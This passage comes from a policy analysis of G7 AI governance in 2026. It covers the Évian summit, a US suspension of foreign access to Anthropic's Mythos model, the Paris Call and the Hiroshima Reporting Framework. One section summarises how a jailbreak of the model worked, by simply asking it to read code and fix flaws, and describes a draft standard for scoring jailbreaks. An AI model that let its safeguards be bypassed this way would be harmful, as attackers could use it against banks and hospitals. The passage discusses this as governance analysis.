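France and the EU also make a security argument for access. Hospitals and banks in Europe run much of the same software as those in the United States, so Americans benefit when a European organisation reports a flaw and it is fixed. A sudden cut-off would stop that work, while attackers would continue with whatever tools they have. Diplomats at Évian added that G7 countries could use the models to build stronger defences against China. But every additional user is another possible source of leaks, and an ally's bank may guard its access less carefully than Anthropic or the Pentagon would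 like.

Supporters of domestic AI draw a different lesson from June. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, said the order showed that countries cut off from advanced models could be in "an extremely vulnerable position". The only models Washington cannot directly switch off are those a country builds and runs itself. Gomez told the leaders that democracies should make sure the G7 produces "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. He sells such models, but the argument holds regardless of his commercial interest. The French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on "sovereign" AI, on 2 December, the same date as its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

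Domestic models would guarantee Europe's supply of AI but not its quality. A bank that depends on a European model a year behind Mythos may miss flaws that an attacker with a better model can find. Europe therefore needs access to American models at least until it catches up, and Macron was right to present French investment as insurance rather than a replacement for that access.

Altman's forum might have prevented the June dispute, or at least made it easier to settle. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find the technique.

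The Amazon case shows why this would help and why it might not be enough. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique would score low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same, and probably low on breadth. But Anthropic also says that it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which sounds easy to do and easy to discover. A company could conclude from the first two scores that there was nothing to worry about, while a security official could conclude from the other two that the model's safeguards were too easy to bypass. An international forum could decide how to weigh the four scores before the next case arises, although a government could still ignore its decision.

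The disagreement is about whether allies can depend on access that one government can end. The events of June suggest that they can in normal times but not in a crisis, when they would need it most. Allies received no warning of the shutdown. Washington and Anthropic negotiated the return of the models between themselves, and American organisations regained access to Mythos first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, domestic and foreign. Bove concluded that the company still risked another shutdown.

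A trusted partners scheme would not remove this risk, because the United States could remove a country from the list as easily as it had added it. To make access dependable, Washington would have to limit its own freedom to act. It could promise notice before suspending access, publish the conditions for a suspension, or let allies run copies of the models on their own territory. The last option would protect allies best, but American security officials would find it the hardest to accept. Press accounts of the Évian talks do not mention any of these measures.

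### What officials did after the summit

The digital ministers discussed the security of frontier models at their online meeting on 20 October, which the United States attended. France then issued a chair's statement, which represents only the presidency's position. 春夏冬 describes the statement in detail, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

The statement is more specific about dangers than anything the leaders adopted in June. It covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system. It also covers deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, before release and while a model is in use. According to the statement, members need to coordinate how they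 understand risks and incidents and share information about them.

The statement favours using existing bodies and frameworks for the practical work over creating a new institution. These include an international network of government AI testers, technical standards organisations, an OECD working party and the Reporting Framework. Developers would cooperate voluntarily.

Coordination within the G7 is also a problem, because four of its groups already deal with parts of the subject. They are one group under the digital ministers, one made up of national cybersecurity agencies, the finance ministries' cyber expert group, and the foreign ministries' Ise-Shima Cyber Group. The ministers considered setting up a high-level group to connect them, especially if a serious development involving frontier models unfolded quickly, but this remains only an option. The June order was arguably such a development,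 since it involved trade controls, bank security and diplomacy in the same week. According to 春夏冬, the statement also does not deal with foreign access to American models.

Neither the finance ministers and central bank governors nor the cyber expert group appears to have published anything by early December on the tasks the leaders set in June. They may have met privately, and officials have good reason to share information about vulnerabilities confidentially. The leaders asked for no public result, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether anyone carried out the tasks.

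Other governments tried to set up a more permanent arrangement. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which major economies use to coordinate financial regulation. The proposed board resembles what Altman had asked for at the lunch.

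On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which lists the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts it builds on. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, shared reporting of serious incidents and ways for developers to shut their models down. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and left the text open to others. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine, now including Japan and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed.

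Four of the seven G7 countries therefore support the Paris Call, while Germany, Italy and the United States are on neither list. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The signatories say they want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", but none of them promises to keep a model available to users in another country.

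## Continuity with Hiroshima and Kananaskis: what France kept, added and dropped

Most of the G7's long-running work on AI goes through its digital ministers, who met in Paris on 29 May 2026, about two weeks before the summit. They adopted the principles on children's safety and the Paris declaration, a wider text that also covers the security of AI, its use by small firms and its energy consumption. France inherited projects in these areas from earlier presidencies.

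### The revised Reporting Framework

In the Paris declaration, the G7 ministers "commend" the revised Reporting Framework, the public questionnaire on the Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD (2026) had launched the revised version, 2.0, in Paris the day before.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, and organisations could answer at any length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 of the resulting reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Many organisations described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some developers of the largest models, who face the most public scrutiny, gave vaguer answers than smaller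 firms and relied on links to their own policy documents.

Version 2.0 keeps the seven sections but combines multiple-choice questions with free text, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*. It has different questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them, and "deployers", which use AI in their own work. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These changes should help address the main complaint about the first round, that reports were hard to compare.

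They do less to make the reports informative about danger. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that version 2.0 asks about systemic risks and invites organisations to describe where their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But it does not ask which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses each one. A company could therefore complete the report without naming any of its own risks.

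Suppose two banks use chatbots to advise customers, and both report that staff review the answers and a committee handles incidents. A reader would learn that both banks have a process and who is responsible for it, but not whether the chatbots give bad advice in one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand, or whether the committee has ever met.

The OECD would not catch a false answer either, since it states on its page of published reports that it does not review or verify their content. The rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* allowed it to delist an organisation whose actions contradicted its own report, but someone would first have to discover the discrepancy.

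The reports still have some value. Customers, journalists and regulators can hold a company to what it has said publicly, and writing a report can expose gaps that managers had not noticed. But companies choose what to disclose. Saeri and colleagues studied the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 85% of those developing general-purpose AI acknowledged the risk of discrimination, while only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with people's. The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed. There is little reason to expect a voluntary questionnaire to correct this imbalance if it doesn't ask about specific risks.

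### Who reports

春夏冬 noted that 19 organisations had reported by the end of April 2025 and that 31 had reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026. This comparison overstates the pace of growth, because the first version had attracted 25 organisations by the end of 2025. Four more joined version 2.0 in November 2026, bringing its total to 35.

The OECD list also changed considerably between rounds. Sixteen of the original 25 organisations had reported again by 2 October, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but nine had not, including Amazon and SoftBank. France went from no organisations to nine, more than the total net increase of six. Japan fell from nine to seven and the United States from seven to six.

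The French newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Cohere, from Canada, is the main newcomer that builds large general-purpose models. Version 2.0 has therefore brought in smaller firms and users of AI, as the OECD intended, but it has added little information about the most powerful systems.

In May the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to report under the new version and encouraged them to do so by 1 September, but only about 20 of them had published a report by late November. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, made the pledge but is not on the list of reports. Meta is not on either list.

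### Small firms: from a roadmap to a self-assessment

By the end of its presidency, Canada had delivered the blueprint and toolkit that the leaders had promised small and medium-sized firms at Kananaskis. The digital ministers' declaration, adopted in Montréal on 9 December 2025, describes the SME AI Adoption Blueprint as a collection of practical uses across sectors (G7, 2025). The toolkit draws on the Hiroshima process and gives guidance on deploying AI responsibly.

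France continued this work with an AI readiness tool, which the G7 developed with the OECD. A furniture maker with 30 employees could use the blueprint to see what similar firms do with AI, and the readiness tool to check whether its own staff and computer systems are ready for it. The G7 ministers promised to make the tool available to all companies on a training website that the employment ministers had created.

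This is the clearest case of one presidency building on another, but the later promises would cost governments less. The small-firm passages of the Paris declaration mention training, but not the investment or computing power that the leaders had offered at Kananaskis. The furniture maker can learn from a questionnaire that it lacks skilled staff, but gets no money to pay for them. The ministers also set no target for how many firms should use the tool or adopt AI as a result, so it will be hard to tell whether it works.

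### Energy: what survived American reservations

The Paris declaration names and builds on the work plan on AI and energy that the leaders requested at Kananaskis, and repeats the warning that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids. Ministers agreed to strengthen the "voluntary sharing of knowledge" about making AI models and hardware more efficient. They also took note of a French overview, requested in the work plan, of ways to measure the energy and resources that models consume.

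France wanted more on the sustainability of data centres. Agence Europe reported that Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, acknowledged this after the meeting but called it "a huge step" that the United States now accepted the need to discuss the subject. She also conceded that expecting precise and robust action from Washington would be "highly ambitious", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026).

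No public draft shows which sentences the American delegation removed, but the final text contains clues. Ministers wrote about natural resources and "negative externalities" (costs that fall on other people) without mentioning climate, carbon, emissions or water. They called for "durable" energy, an unusual phrase in English that uses the French word for "sustainable". They also blamed the pressure on grids partly on "current energy production levels", which suggests building more power stations as much as using less power.

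The published G7 text has two stray closing brackets in a sentence about energy systems, one after "resilience" and one after "affordable". Negotiators usually bracket wording they have not yet agreed on, so these are probably left over from a late dispute over that sentence.

The ministers "commend" the Reporting Framework but only "note" most of the French papers on energy and resources. In diplomatic language, noting a paper means acknowledging it without endorsing its contents. France could publish its research under the G7's banner, but it did not get the other members to adopt the findings.

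### What France added

France's most useful addition is a shared vocabulary for "open" AI. Companies use the word for different things, from publishing everything needed to rebuild a model to publishing only its weights, the numbers learned in training. The G7 ministers' *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (G7, 2026) sets out four levels of openness. It came from a three-month partnership with the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

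| Level | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source AI with open data | Published | Published in full | Open source |
| Open source AI | Published | Published, or described in detail where sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
| Open weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

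At all four levels, the developer releases the weights and the code needed to run the model free of charge. An open source licence lets anyone use, inspect, modify and redistribute the model without restrictions.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is no longer close to the frontier, but its licence is a good test of the scheme. Meta gives away the weights and has described its Llama models as open source. However, companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need Meta's permission to use it. The licence also denies people and companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and it bans a list of uses. These commercial, geographical and use restrictions put Llama 4 at the lowest level, "weights available AI". A French start-up that relied on the word "open" could build its product on a model it had no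 right to use.

The typology is non-binding, and a company that mislabels its model faces no penalty. It also measures how much a developer shares, not whether sharing it is safe. The ministers mention dual-use concerns and security vulnerabilities but leave closer study of risks such as malicious use to "future work". They count "strategic digital autonomy" among the benefits of openness. Two weeks later, Washington's order against Anthropic gave their governments a practical reason to want that autonomy.

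The second addition is a "Meta-detector" for AI-generated content, an open-source French tool unrelated to the company Meta. It runs several detectors on the same item so users can compare the results. If three detectors each misjudged 10% of images and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about 3% of the time. But detectors can fail on the same images, such as those from a generator new to all of them, and a vote then helps much less. The G7 ministers promised further expert talks on detection, which "may" help improve the tool, but they did not adopt it as a joint project.

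The ministers also agreed to begin talks with the OECD and an international network of government AI testers on comparing frameworks for assessing AI risk. If one developer rates a model's ability to help with cyberattacks as "high" and another uses a five-point scale, a government cannot easily tell which model is more dangerous. A common scale would make models easier to compare and the Hiroshima reports more useful. The ministers' stated aims include "driving adoption of AI", so they presented even this work on risk partly as a way to get more people to use AI.

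### Accumulation or a change of purpose?

On one reading, each presidency has added to what Japan began. Under Italy's presidency, the G7 had the OECD develop the Reporting Framework, which opened in February 2025. Canada then wrote the toolkit for small firms, and France presided over the revision. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, governments that support the process, has also grown. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region, and by August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU, according to 春夏冬. The Hiroshima process was also one of the foundations of the October chair's statement on frontier AI.

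The other reading is that the G7 has moved from governing risk to promoting adoption and has left the Hiroshima work to ministers. The leaders' texts support the second part. The leaders named the Hiroshima process five times at Kananaskis, but at Évian they did not name it in their call on minors or in the growth statement. The other seven Évian texts do not deal with AI governance.

The Paris declaration partly supports both readings. Outside its section on children, the word "adoption" appears about 20 times and "risk" or "risks" five times. But the ministers made secure AI their first priority and adoption their second. They also warned of misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons capabilities, which was more specific than anything the Kananaskis leaders had said.

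The Reporting Framework has also broadened. The G7 wrote the code of conduct for developers of advanced systems, but version 2.0 of the framework invites reports from a much wider group. The OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that sharing these practices would "contribute to the adoption of AI". Part of the apparent expansion is therefore also a change of purpose, towards encouraging adoption.

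Commitment counts seem to support the second reading. Bitter, of the G7 Research Group, found that digital subjects made up 47% of the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis and a smaller share at Évian, though he gives no figure for Évian. Kirton's counts for the nine Évian texts, which total 182 commitments, allow a rough estimate. The call on minors contains 14 of these, or about 8%. The growth statement contains another 21, not all of them digital, but even if all were counted, the two texts together would account for only 19%.

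The fall is real, but it is a poor measure of how much the G7 did on AI. The share depends on how many commitments the leaders made on other subjects. Without the 35 on critical minerals, the call on minors would rise from 8% to almost 10% of the total, with no change in digital policy. The count also gives a promise to "raise awareness" of a questionnaire the same weight as a demand that companies remove sexual images of children. It covers only leaders' declarations, so it leaves out the openness typology, the readiness tool and everything else the ministers adopted in Paris. Bitter himself argues that the substance of the Évian commitments more than made up for their smaller number.

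Compliance scores are not much more help. Kirton's average of 92% for AI dates from 2025, too early to properly assess the promises leaders made that June. The Montréal declaration allows a rough check of some of them. By December 2025 the G7 had published the blueprint and the toolkit, launched its network of public-sector AI officials and held the promised "rapid solution labs". The catalogue of shared government software was still in development, and the exchange of skilled workers had become a plan to support opportunities for students. This is a good record for six months' work, but it measures only what officials produced, so the blueprint would count as a promise kept even if no firm read it.

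On balance, the first reading describes the ministers' work better. The second is right that the leaders stopped mentioning Hiroshima, but wrong about what replaced it. Most of what the leaders wrote about AI at Évian concerned harm to children, with a shorter passage on finance and cybersecurity, and they did not adopt another programme to promote the technology. They therefore paid more attention to risk than they had at Kananaskis, though in fewer areas and without using the framework the G7 had built to address it.

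Whether a project survived the change of presidency seems to have depended partly on who ran it. The OECD manages the Reporting Framework and helped develop the readiness tool, so both had staff who stayed when the presidency moved from Ottawa to Paris. Canada's GovAI Grand Challenge and the public-sector network that ran it relied more on the country holding the presidency. The Paris declaration mentions neither, and its text on AI in government covers guidelines for public procurement instead.
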